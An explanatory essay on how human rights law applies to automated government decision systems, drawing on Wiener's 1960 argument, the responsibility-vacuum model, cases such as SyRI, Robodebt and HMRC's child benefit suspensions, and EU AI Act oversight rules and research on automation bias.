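# Protecting universal human rights when machines decide faster than people can

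## What human rights require of whoever makes a decision

Human rights are moral and legal standards meant to protect every person in every country from severe abuse. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* include the right to a fair trial, the right not to be tortured and the right to education. Many of these rights matter most when one party makes a decision about another, such as when an official refuses a pension, a judge keeps a suspect in jail or a soldier fires at someone. Software now makes or shapes many such decisions, often faster and in greater numbers than people could, and protections designed around human officials may no longer work.

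An automated decision system is software that decides, formally or in practice, a matter affecting a person, such as a benefit claim, a loan or the choice of a target. Langford (2020) points out in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that Norway was already using fully automated legal decisions to calculate housing benefits in 1972. Programs of that generation applied rules that people had written. A learning system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data and not only from written rules, so it can reject a claim on grounds that nobody chose and nobody can readily state. Both kinds of system can wrong a claimant, but when people wrote the rules, an official can at least look up the one that applied.

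### Moral rights and legal rights

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* reproduces the philosopher James Nickel's definition, in which people have human rights simply because they are people. This makes the rights universal, so a prisoner, a tourist and a stateless person hold them as fully as a citizen does. Nickel adds that many people consider human rights independent, meaning that anyone can use them to criticise a government whether or not its law recognises them.

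That second claim distinguishes moral rights from legal ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on rights, moral rights rest on moral reasons, while legal rights derive from a society's laws. Suppose a statute lets an agency cut off a disabled man's pension without telling him why. He has no right to an explanation under that statute, but he may still have a moral right to one. When his supporters call the statute a violation, they mean that it violates this moral right.

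States have written most of the rights at issue into treaties and agreed to obey them. Philosophers have long doubted whether rights can exist independently of law, but even someone who shares that doubt can ask whether a government that automates its decisions is keeping its treaty commitments.

### The texts, and the duties in them

The starting point is the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). According to the UN guide *The International Bill of Human Rights*, 48 states voted for the Declaration, none voted against and eight abstained. Its drafters wanted it to set out general principles and planned a separate treaty to define specific rights and their limits. That treaty became two covenants, which were not completed until 1966. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) covers rights such as life, liberty, fair trial and free expression,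 and the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) covers work, social security, health and education. The covenants bind the states that join them, whereas the General Assembly proclaimed the Declaration only as "a common standard of achievement".

Regional treaties add further obligations. The European Convention on Human Rights matters most for the court case below. The European Social Charter and, in the Americas, the Protocol of San Salvador both contain a right to social security.

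A committee of experts monitors each covenant and publishes its interpretation of the treaty in general comments. These comments carry less weight than the treaty text because states never signed them, but they are the most detailed account available of what the treaties require. Much of what follows relies on them.

In its UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on social security, the body that monitors the economic and social covenant divides the state's obligations into three, a division it applies to every human right:

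- To respect a right, the state must not interfere with it. A ministry breaches this duty if its own software arbitrarily cuts people off.
- To protect a right, the state must stop others from interfering with it. If a private contractor runs the benefit scheme, the state has to regulate and monitor the contractor and penalise failures, and it keeps responsibility for the system as a whole.
- To fulfil a right, the state must take positive steps, such as setting up a scheme in the first place, telling people about it, and paying those who cannot provide for themselves.

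(What companies themselves owe is a separate and harder matter.)

The two covenants differ in how soon states must put rights into effect. Under article 2 of the economic and social covenant, a state works towards full realisation progressively, "to the maximum of its available resources". But it must guarantee freedom from discrimination at once, so a shortage of money may justify a modest pension but not a pension system that treats one ethnic group worse. The civil and political covenant applies in full immediately. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) rules out political, social, cultural or economic excuses for failing to put the covenant's rights into effect. A state therefore cannot defend an unfair automated trial procedure by arguing that judges are expensive.

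### Outcomes and procedures

Some human rights are rights to an outcome, meaning they concern what happens to a person. Article 6 of the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights prohibits arbitrary killing, and article 26 requires equal protection of the law without discrimination. Article 9 of the United Nations covenant on economic and social rights recognizes the right to social security, as do articles 22 and 25 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

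Other rights concern how a decision is made and what a person can do about it afterwards. Article 10 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights give people the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Article 8 of the Declaration and article 2(3) of the Covenant give them the right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to have a violation recognised, stopped and repaired.

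Police must tell a person the reasons for an arrest when they make it (article 9(2)), and an accused person has the right to a detailed account of the charge in a language he or she understands (article 14(3)). However, neither covenant contains a general right to reasons for every official decision. For social security, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has filled much of this gap by interpretation. Before an authority interferes with someone's benefit, it must consult those affected, disclose the planned measure fully and in good time, give reasonable notice, and make legal recourse and legal help available. It may withdraw or reduce a benefit only on reasonable grounds found in national law, and with due process.

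Automation can improve outcomes and damage procedures at the same time. If a benefits program makes half as many mistakes as the clerks it replaced, more people receive what the law promises them, which is a gain for the right to social security. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, suggests that people might come to claim access to better-than-human systems as a right, for instance under the right to the highest attainable standard of health. Langford argues that human decision-making is also a "black box", full of implicit bias, custom, laziness and error, and that critics should try to minimise danger whether it comes from a person or a program.

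This argument seems right, or nearly so, for rights to an outcome, where what matters is how many people are wronged and who they are. It carries less weight for rights to a procedure. Someone whose claim the accurate program wrongly refuses is not helped by its average accuracy, and still has a right to notice, an explanation and a hearing. These articles do not settle whether that person also has a right to have a human, and not only a machine, decide or review the matter.

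The two groups of rights also overlap. Article 6 prohibits depriving anyone of life "arbitrarily", which brings procedure into the most basic outcome right. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), discussing the right to enter one's own country, explains that even interference provided for by law should be reasonable in the particular circumstances. If the same reading applies to article 6, a killing could violate the right to life partly because of how a person or machine decided on it.

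### When a right may give way

States may limit many of these rights. Article 29 of the Declaration allows limits set by law to secure other people's rights or to meet the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare. The civil and political covenant instead allows limits in individual articles, including article 12 on movement and article 19 on expression. In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, article 4 of the covenant lets a state temporarily suspend some rights, but never the right to life or the prohibitions on torture and slavery.

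General Comment No. 27 contains the clearest account of how to judge a limit on a right. The limit must be set out in a law precise enough that officials do not have unlimited discretion. It must serve one of the purposes listed in the treaty, be suited to that purpose, and be the least intrusive measure that would achieve it. The harm to the right must be proportionate to the interest the state wants to protect, and the core of the right must remain intact. The state must show that the limit is necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee applies the test to each use of the law as well as to the law itself, and expects the authorities to give reasons. This is awkward for anyone who automates decisions, because software can apply a proportionate law and still produce a disproportionate decision.

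The Hague District Court (2020) applied the test to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, after campaigners sued. SyRI linked files from several public bodies, gave points for each warning sign, and flagged people whose score passed a fixed threshold. People had set the indicators beforehand, and the judges saw no sign of machine learning, though the law allowed it. A flag could not be the sole basis for a penalty. The court had to decide whether the system complied with article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

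Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the judges accepted that it met a pressing need, given uncontested estimates of half a billion to a billion euros in welfare fraud. They did not require proof in advance that SyRI was effective. The state lost when the court weighed this aim against the intrusion. The risk model, its indicators and the data in any given project were secret, and nobody had a duty to tell people that a report on them existed, though it could stay on file for two years. The court held that the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion, and that the legislation was therefore unlawful. The ruling concerned the legislation in its existing form, so a more open version might have survived.

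### Who answers when software stops a benefit

Suppose a city pays housing benefit through an automated system. The software confuses a school cook with a well-paid woman of the same name, and the cook's payments stop. Langford cites a UN report of 1,132 eligibility errors in a real system in Ontario, affecting payments worth 101 million US dollars. He could find no evidence of the same problem in later audits, and wonders whether the province fixed it.

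People will ask who is responsible for the cook's lost rent money, and the question can mean at least four things.

Responsibility, in the broad sense, lies with whoever had the job of getting the decision right. Here that is the city, which cannot hand the job to its software. In international law, the state is also responsible. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that any public authority, national or local, can put the state in breach of its obligations, and that a government may not avoid responsibility by pointing to another branch.

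Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The head of the benefits office might owe that explanation to a tribunal or the city council. Saying "The system flagged her" describes what happened without justifying it, so the office would still owe an explanation.

Liability is a legal obligation to pay or repair, and it may exist without moral blame. The city can owe the cook her arrears and late fees even if every employee took reasonable care.

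Blame is a judgement that a particular person did wrong. It usually assumes that the person knew or should have known about the problem and could have acted otherwise. An analyst who saw the name-matching fail in tests and kept quiet would deserve some blame. If the staff tested carefully and still missed the error, perhaps nobody does.

Treating these as the same makes automation look either more or less dangerous than it is. Shany warns that the difficulty of finding a specific person responsible for what an algorithm does might erode the right to an effective remedy. The warning is sound in practice, because each party in a long chain of developers, suppliers and users can blame another. In principle, though, the cook can get a remedy without anyone identifying the person at fault, as long as a body is liable and a tribunal can order it to pay.

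However, payment is not enough for torture, arbitrary killing or enforced disappearance. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to bring those responsible to justice and does not allow states to relieve officials of personal responsibility. If a machine's part in a killing means that there is no one to punish, the state cannot meet this requirement of the treaty.

### A three-part test

No treaty sets a single test for automated decisions, but the duties above can be combined into one. A state protects a right only if it prevents violations as far as its duty requires, if someone must answer for the violations that still happen, and if the victims can get a remedy.

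The duty of prevention is qualified because no authority avoids every mistake, with or without computers. When private parties pose the danger, the UN Human Rights Committee asks for due diligence, a standard of care rather than a guarantee of success. The care required should depend on what is at stake. The city can pay the cook her arrears in June, but no later payment can undo a death, so a system that selects targets has to meet the test almost entirely through prevention.

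Someone should have to answer for a wrong decision even when the victims get their money back. If a fund automatically repaid every wrongly stopped benefit, nobody would need to find out why the software kept confusing people, or whether it confused people with foreign names more often. The Committee says that failing to investigate alleged violations can itself be a breach, and that impunity for the gravest violations may contribute to more of them.

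Holding people accountable for a scandal can also leave the victim no better off. The minister resigns and the contractor loses the contract, but the cook has still lost her flat. In the Committee's view, a state that makes no reparation has not met its duty to provide a remedy, and the violation must also stop. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights lists restitution, compensation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition as forms of reparation, and asks states to fund legal help as far as their resources allow. The right to a remedy may also require interim measures while a case is open. If someone's rent is due on the first of the month, an order to resume payments now may help her more than a judgment in her favour two years later.

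## What it means for a machine to decide beyond human speed

The cook whose housing benefit stopped can get an order to resume payments only if somebody notices the mistake before her rent falls due. That is harder when software works faster than its supervisors. But "faster than people" can mean several things, and each causes its own kind of trouble:

- Latency is the time a system takes over one decision.
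- Throughput is the number of decisions a system makes in a given time.
- Understanding can lag behind action, meaning that a system acts before anyone can explain why it acted as it did.
- Better performance means that a system makes fewer mistakes than people at the same task, however long it takes.

Latency and throughput are easy to confuse. A program that takes an hour to settle each claim is slow, but an agency running ten thousand copies of it can settle ten thousand claims an hour.

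### An example of each

An airbag acts too fast for a driver to approve its decision. According to Bosch's *Electronic airbag control unit*, the unit takes ten milliseconds to work out from its sensors whether the car has bumped a parked vehicle or is in a severe collision, and the bag is full within 30 milliseconds. But the airbag lacks the other three kinds of speed. A given car may never need its airbag, so throughput is close to zero. Engineers choose the thresholds beforehand and can explain them. Mueller's *Airbags* gives about 16 miles per hour for someone wearing a seat belt and 10 to 12 for someone without one. An engineer with the same sensor readings and enough time would probably judge the crash at least as well as the unit does.

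Automated debt notices show how machines can exceed human speed through volume, even when no single decision is needed in milliseconds. In 2016 Australia's government replaced manual checks on welfare debts with an automated system, later notorious as Robodebt. According to the Australian Senate, the system issued about 20,000 notices a week, which had previously been a year's workload. Its method, averaging a person's income, was simple enough for a clerk to follow and no better than a clerk's work, since a court later found that it could not establish that a debt existed.

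People sometimes understand a game-playing program's move only long after it is played. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. AlphaGo was playing at the pace of a human match, but it was also stronger than Lee, winning four of the five games, so its strength may partly explain why people were slow to understand the move. But software that has taught itself chess to only a modest amateur standard can also play moves that its programmers cannot explain until they have studied them, and still lose the game.

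A machine can outperform people without being faster than they are. A hypothetical diagnostic program could take two days over each scan, handle one patient at a time and explain its reasoning in terms a radiologist can follow, yet still miss fewer tumours than the hospital's specialists. The specialists would have time to check its results and full power to overrule them, but doing so might leave patients worse off, and slowing the program down would not help with that.

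Most systems that worry human rights lawyers combine several of these, but each causes a different problem. With low latency, nobody can step in quickly enough to stop an individual decision. With high throughput, somebody could check any given decision but not all of them. When understanding lags, an official may have the time and authority to explain a decision to a claimant but not know the reasons for it.

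### Wiener's argument from 1960

The classic argument that machines can outrun human control comes from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written the book *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute a comforting belief. Many people held that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. They inferred that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can step in and change its course whenever they like. His argument against this runs as follows:

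1. Machines can go beyond what their designers foresaw, even though people built them.
2. People may come to understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.
3. People control things by feedback, so they need information about what is happening while they can still act on it.
4. Criticism of a machine may therefore come too late to prevent the harm.

Wiener's working example for the first premise was the checkers programs developed at IBM. Such a program gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, then played the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing to review past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People had chosen the factors, but the program had set the final weights that determined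 how it played. Wiener used this example to answer the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that wasn't put into it, arguing that a designer can supply everything a machine starts with and still not know what it will do.

In the second premise he grants that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they will never comprehend. But they may not comprehend it in the time the machine takes to act, or even within a few generations. More recent work on chess supports both points. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered the game by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts and got better at solving them. The paper concludes that AlphaZero's knowledge may extend beyond what humans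 knew but is not beyond human grasp. Still, learning these concepts took a new research method and some of the best players alive, years after the program had started winning. Somebody facing eviction cannot wait that long for an explanation.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which is the least obvious. Wiener contrasts a paralysed patient, who cannot move, with a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no reliable signal about the position of his body. Similarly, someone in charge of a fast machine can have a working off switch but no way of knowing when to use it until it is too late.

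Wiener's example of a bottle factory illustrates that a machine need not be fast in absolute terms to escape control, as long as it acts faster than information reaches the people in charge. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have shut the line down on any afternoon, but he lacked a timely report comparing production with sales. Wiener says the trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

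Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, and apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

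Samuel may well be right about where a machine's strategy comes from, and that will matter in deciding whom to blame, but it does little to weaken Wiener's conclusion. A program can beat its own author because a programmer can write every rule without working out what the rules imply. And the bottle factory has no originality, since it does exactly what its owner asked.

The first premise rules out another way to control a machine that people cannot correct while it runs, which is to think everything through beforehand. This works quite well for airbags, where the task is narrow and Bosch runs more than 1.8 million crash simulations to prepare a control unit for one vehicle model. Even there, planning missed some dangers. Mueller cites a US government estimate that inflating front airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most were passengers, and more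 than 90 per cent of those passengers were infants and children. Regulators changed the rules so that manufacturers could fit less forceful bags from the 1998 models, and later required sensors that adjust to small occupants. People did eventually control the airbag, but through feedback that took years and came from deaths.

Wiener shows that criticism may come too late, but his examples don't establish how often it does. Finding out requires looking at particular systems and the people assigned to watch them.

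### The responsibility vacuum

Organisations often try to keep control by requiring a person to approve each decision. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) examines what happens to that arrangement as decisions multiply. It focuses on software development, where AI agents write code, automatic tests check it and a human reviewer must approve it before release. Romanchuk and Bondar say their analysis applies wherever machines produce decisions quickly and people approve them one at a time, which would include many welfare and immigration offices.

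The model depends on the definitions of authority and capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if they hold the formal right to put it into effect and the organisation treats them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand the decision. Someone has capacity if, in the time available, they can reconstruct what went into the decision, how the result was reached and how it might be wrong, well enough to answer for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the underlying material, so an expert who has no time to examine a decision lacks capacity.

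A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. For a decision D and any person or body E:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not [Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D)]

The same party must both understand a decision and be able to stop it. If an analyst understands a refusal but cannot stop it, and a manager signs it without understanding it, the vacuum remains. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that the vacuum can arise even when every person and program works as intended. They call the result "ritual review", in which people still sign decisions but no longer understand them.

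Whether machines decide beyond human speed depends on two rates: G, the number of decisions needing approval in a given time, and H, the verification capacity, or the number that people can properly check in that time. Reviewers can examine every case while G is no greater than H, but they have less time for each case once G exceeds H. When G exceeds τH, where τ (tau) is the model's name for some multiple of H, reviewers have too little time to reconstruct any of the decisions, and approval rests on secondhand signs such as a passed test. The value of τ varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewers' expertise and their tools.

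The conclusion holds under five conditions:

1. The system can produce decisions faster than any fixed group of reviewers can check them.
2. A person must formally approve each one.
3. Nobody is responsible for decisions as a batch.
4. The organisation favours output over careful checking.
5. Authority attaches to the single decision and not to the batch or the system.

The third and fifth conditions are nearly the same. One way out is to drop them and make somebody answerable for a whole batch or for the system. Another is to limit output to what people can check. The last option Romanchuk and Bondar describe is to let the system decide openly and make the organisation liable for the results. They admit that this only makes the vacuum for individual decisions official, without filling it.

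The most useful part of the paper is its explanation of why adding automatic checks, a manager's natural response to mistakes, may not help. Reviewers have a fixed amount of time. Each new check adds a green tick to the screen, and reading a tick is quicker than reading a file, so reviewers under pressure spend more of their time on ticks. Eventually the office arranges its work around the ticks and people stop opening the files. At that point H has fallen, although the office employs as many reviewers as before. If a tick beside "identity confirmed" in the cook's file comes from the same name-matching that confused her with someone else, it repeats the error in a more reassuring form.

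Romanchuk and Bondar do not put this down to laziness, or to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Past the threshold, they argue, even a perfectly alert reviewer has nothing but the ticks to go on. (Experiments on what reviewers actually do are a separate matter, for the next section.)

Their claim needs a qualification. Extra checks don't help the reviewer if they only add information about the same cases. A check that removes cases from review lowers G, and if it does so by leaving people's payments unchanged, its mistakes cost the treasury money without depriving anyone of a benefit.

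The bigger limitation is that this is a conceptual model without measurements. Romanchuk and Bondar timed no reviewers, and their code examples are schematic. They say that nobody has to measure τ because the argument requires only that it exists. This is fair as arithmetic, since any fixed staff can be given more work than it can handle. But the model can't be used to determine whether a particular office has reached that point, partly because "capacity" means being able to understand a decision well enough to answer for it, and no instrument measures that. They also assert, without showing, that understanding collapses at a threshold rather than fading gradually. Reviewers might instead check one case in ten carefully and approve the rest without checking, in which case only some decisions would have a responsible person behind them.

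### Fifty thousand decisions a day

Having people review every automated decision quickly becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. In a hypothetical agency, software issues 50,000 benefit decisions a day, and a proper review of one decision takes 15 minutes. A reviewer working seven hours a day can complete 28 reviews, so the agency would need about 1,786 reviewers to check every decision.

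The agency has 50 reviewers, so each must sign 1,000 decisions a day, which leaves about 25 seconds per decision. Nobody can read a tenancy agreement and a year of payslips in that time. In the model's terms, G is 50,000 and H is 1,400, so decisions arrive almost 36 times faster than people can check them. Better software would help, but even if it halved the time a proper review takes, the agency would still need about 893 reviewers.

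Suppose instead that the reviewers stop trying to approve everything and spend 15 minutes on each of 1,400 randomly chosen cases. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, the software makes 500 mistakes a day and the reviewers can expect to find 14 of them. From those, the agency can learn by evening that something is going wrong, and perhaps what. Sampling can therefore make someone answerable for the system, but most claimants still have no reviewer, and the other 486 people with wrong decisions remain unidentified and get no direct help.

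The agency could also have people review only some cases. If one decision in ten goes against the claimant, reviewing only those would take about 179 reviewers for 5,000 cases a day. This is expensive but no longer absurd, and it puts the effort where a right is most obviously at stake. But the software's decisions would still determine which cases people review, so an award that is too low but not a refusal would never reach a reviewer.

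### Decisions that can be slowed or undone

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still argue that speed matters only where decisions cannot be reversed or slowed. If the agency can restore a benefit next month and pay the arrears, late criticism is nearly as good as early criticism. If it can cut its output to 1,400 decisions a day, the vacuum disappears. Wiener warned about action that is "fast and irrevocable", and Romanchuk and Bondar exclude reversible and low-stakes actions from their model.

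A recent UK case can test this. HMRC, the tax authority, also pays child benefit, which, with some exceptions, goes only to people who live in the country. In 2025 it used airline passenger data to find claimants who might have moved abroad, stopped their payments at once and wrote to them asking for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended 23,794 claims between August and October. By April 2026 it had found 38 per cent of them fraudulent or incorrect and confirmed 59 per cent, about 14,000, as eligible.

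Some of those people had booked a flight and never taken it. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home by land through the Republic, so the data showed them leaving but not returning. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had caught many such cases by first looking for signs of a current UK job in payroll records. Those staff were not available for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do first and moved it to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped.

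HMRC says that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend. If so, the operation went wrong even though a human approved every case flagged by the data match. It resembles the responsibility vacuum in some respects, because the approvers lacked what they needed to judge a case and an internal audit found that no single senior official was responsible for the operation. But this is only one episode, and the auditors attributed the failure to weak governance and risk management as well as staffing.

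The case appears to favour the sceptic. HMRC could undo the suspensions, and did. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and brought back a simpler payroll check, which it used to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It could also slow down, since no emergency had required it to open thousands of cases. When it started again in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week at first.

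But undoing the decisions took staff time, which HMRC had been short of. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout. Claimants had to do much of the remaining work. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and anyone who did not reply risked losing the benefit altogether. At the end of December, HMRC had still not finished dealing with roughly a thousand eligible claimants. Some people told journalists about the stress and the sudden loss of income, which backdated payments only partly make up for. By April, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

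The power to slow down also did not help until somebody decided to use it, and here HMRC was in the same position as Wiener's factory owner. Its indicators counted compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. It had no direct measure of what was happening to claimants, and overall complaints about child benefit did not rise. Around the middle of October, managers realised from the calls that they had to act. In the week beginning 20 October, HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week.

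How reversible a decision is depends on how long the harm takes to set in compared with how long the authority takes to find out and put things right. An airbag leaves no time to intervene, and neither did the automated trading in the 2010 US stock market crash, at least for a person trying to follow individual trades. A suspended benefit may leave a few weeks, or less for a family with no savings. If the authority can reliably correct a decision before the harm sets in, speed does little harm. But slowing down does not always allow enough time. When a system's reasons take years of research to recover, as AlphaZero's did, a month's pause will not give a claimant an explanation.

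Delay also harms people. Someone waiting for a first payment gains nothing when an agency slows everything to the pace of its reviewers, and fraud checks that never catch up leave less money for others. HMRC's second attempt suggests a better arrangement. Claimants now have a month to prove they are eligible before HMRC suspends anything, so payments continue during slow checks.

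## Whether human oversight protects rights

HMRC says its staff approved every suspension of child benefit, yet about 14,000 eligible claimants lost their payments. When lawmakers worry about automated decisions, they still usually put a person in charge of the machine. There is now a fair amount of evidence on what this achieves.

### Where the overseer stands

Human oversight covers all the arrangements by which people watch, correct or stop a system. It usually takes one of three forms:

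- A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, as HMRC's caseworkers did.
- A person on the loop lets the system act, monitors it, and steps in when something looks wrong.
- A person over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its totals, but does not normally see individual cases.

Nobody is in or on the loop when an airbag responds to a crash, but its engineers are over the loop because they study accident figures and change the thresholds that trigger the airbag.

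Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's position in a decision process, so they can apply even to an overseer who is useless. A reviewer who signs whatever the software gives him is still in the loop, because every decision bears his signature. Wagner (2019) calls this "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*. One of his examples is the EU border guard, who has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller, according to the border agency Frontex. Officers may in theory ignore the software's tips about whom to search, but Wagner thinks it very unlikely that they do, partly because of conversations with people who know the work.

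A person watching a screen with a stop button is "on the loop", whether or not they could press the button in time. Wagner cites studies of partly self-driving cars in which people needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow for most emergencies. A person who signs a monthly report is "over the loop", even if the report leaves out wrongly refused claimants, as HMRC's indicators did.

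### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats met this weakness in the debate about autonomous weapons, and many began to ask for "meaningful" human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what that phrase requires. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who has been brainwashed or is acting under a powerful drug fails this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for control.

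"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" sets out a condition called tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would respond if circumstances were different. A program that tells wolves from huskies may label every test photograph correctly and still fail if it has learned to look for snow in the background, because it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

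The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them accountable. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility can be traced to his earlier choice to drink.

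The reviewer who only signs does nothing to meet either condition. The city's reason for refusing the school cook housing benefit would be that she earns too much, but the software stopped her payments because of her name. It would have done the same if her payslips had shown half the income, and the reviewer would still have signed because he never opened them. Nor can anyone trace the decision to his understanding of her case, because he didn't understand it.

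But somebody else might meet the tracing condition, such as the head of the benefits office, if she has studied how often the name-matching fails and accepted that claimants can blame her when it does. On this account a person does not have to approve each decision, and a signature from someone who does not understand the decision adds nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that someone must always authorise an action shortly before it happens.

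Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. A software supplier and a benefits office could split knowledge and responsibility in the same way, which would be close to what Romanchuk and Bondar call a responsibility vacuum.

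A ministry can have meaningful control over its software and still violate rights, for example by deliberately programming it to cut off foreigners' benefits. Someone can then fairly be held responsible, but the control has not prevented the violation. The account also leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. For social security, human rights law fills part of this gap, since a benefits system should respond to the grounds on which national law lets an authority withdraw a benefit.

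### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places special duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many that employers, lenders, welfare offices and police use to judge people. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates the amendments of 2026, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

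- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

An extra rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

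The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These rules require much more than a signature, but a reviewer who only signs might still comply with them. He could have a training certificate, a clear warning about automation bias, full power to override, and a thousand cases a day. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum workload. A court could read such limits into "effectively" or "necessary support", and that seems the better reading, since nobody can effectively oversee in 25 seconds a case that takes 15 minutes to check. Levitina (2024) similarly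 argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that EU law requires human overseers but pays too little attention to their quality.

Proving a breach would also be hard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that to show that a machine biased an overseer, one must know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. That is simple when the question is whether an applicant's income exceeds a limit. In hiring, the provider and the employer may disagree about what is fair, leaving no agreed answer to compare with. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony looks like the only workable proof.

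No overseer has had to meet these standards yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Pala (2026) reports that industry and member states had doubted whether companies and regulators were ready.

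### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Psychologists were studying how well people oversee machines long before there were laws about it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better on the monitoring task. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

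Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed research on how well people oversee algorithms and found the vast majority of it discouraging. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode pretrial assessment software when it recommended release, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. People can therefore trust a machine too much or distrust it in the wrong cases, so the power to override it helps only if they can tell when it is wrong.

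In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight laws because agencies usually justify buying a system by claiming that it outperforms their staff.

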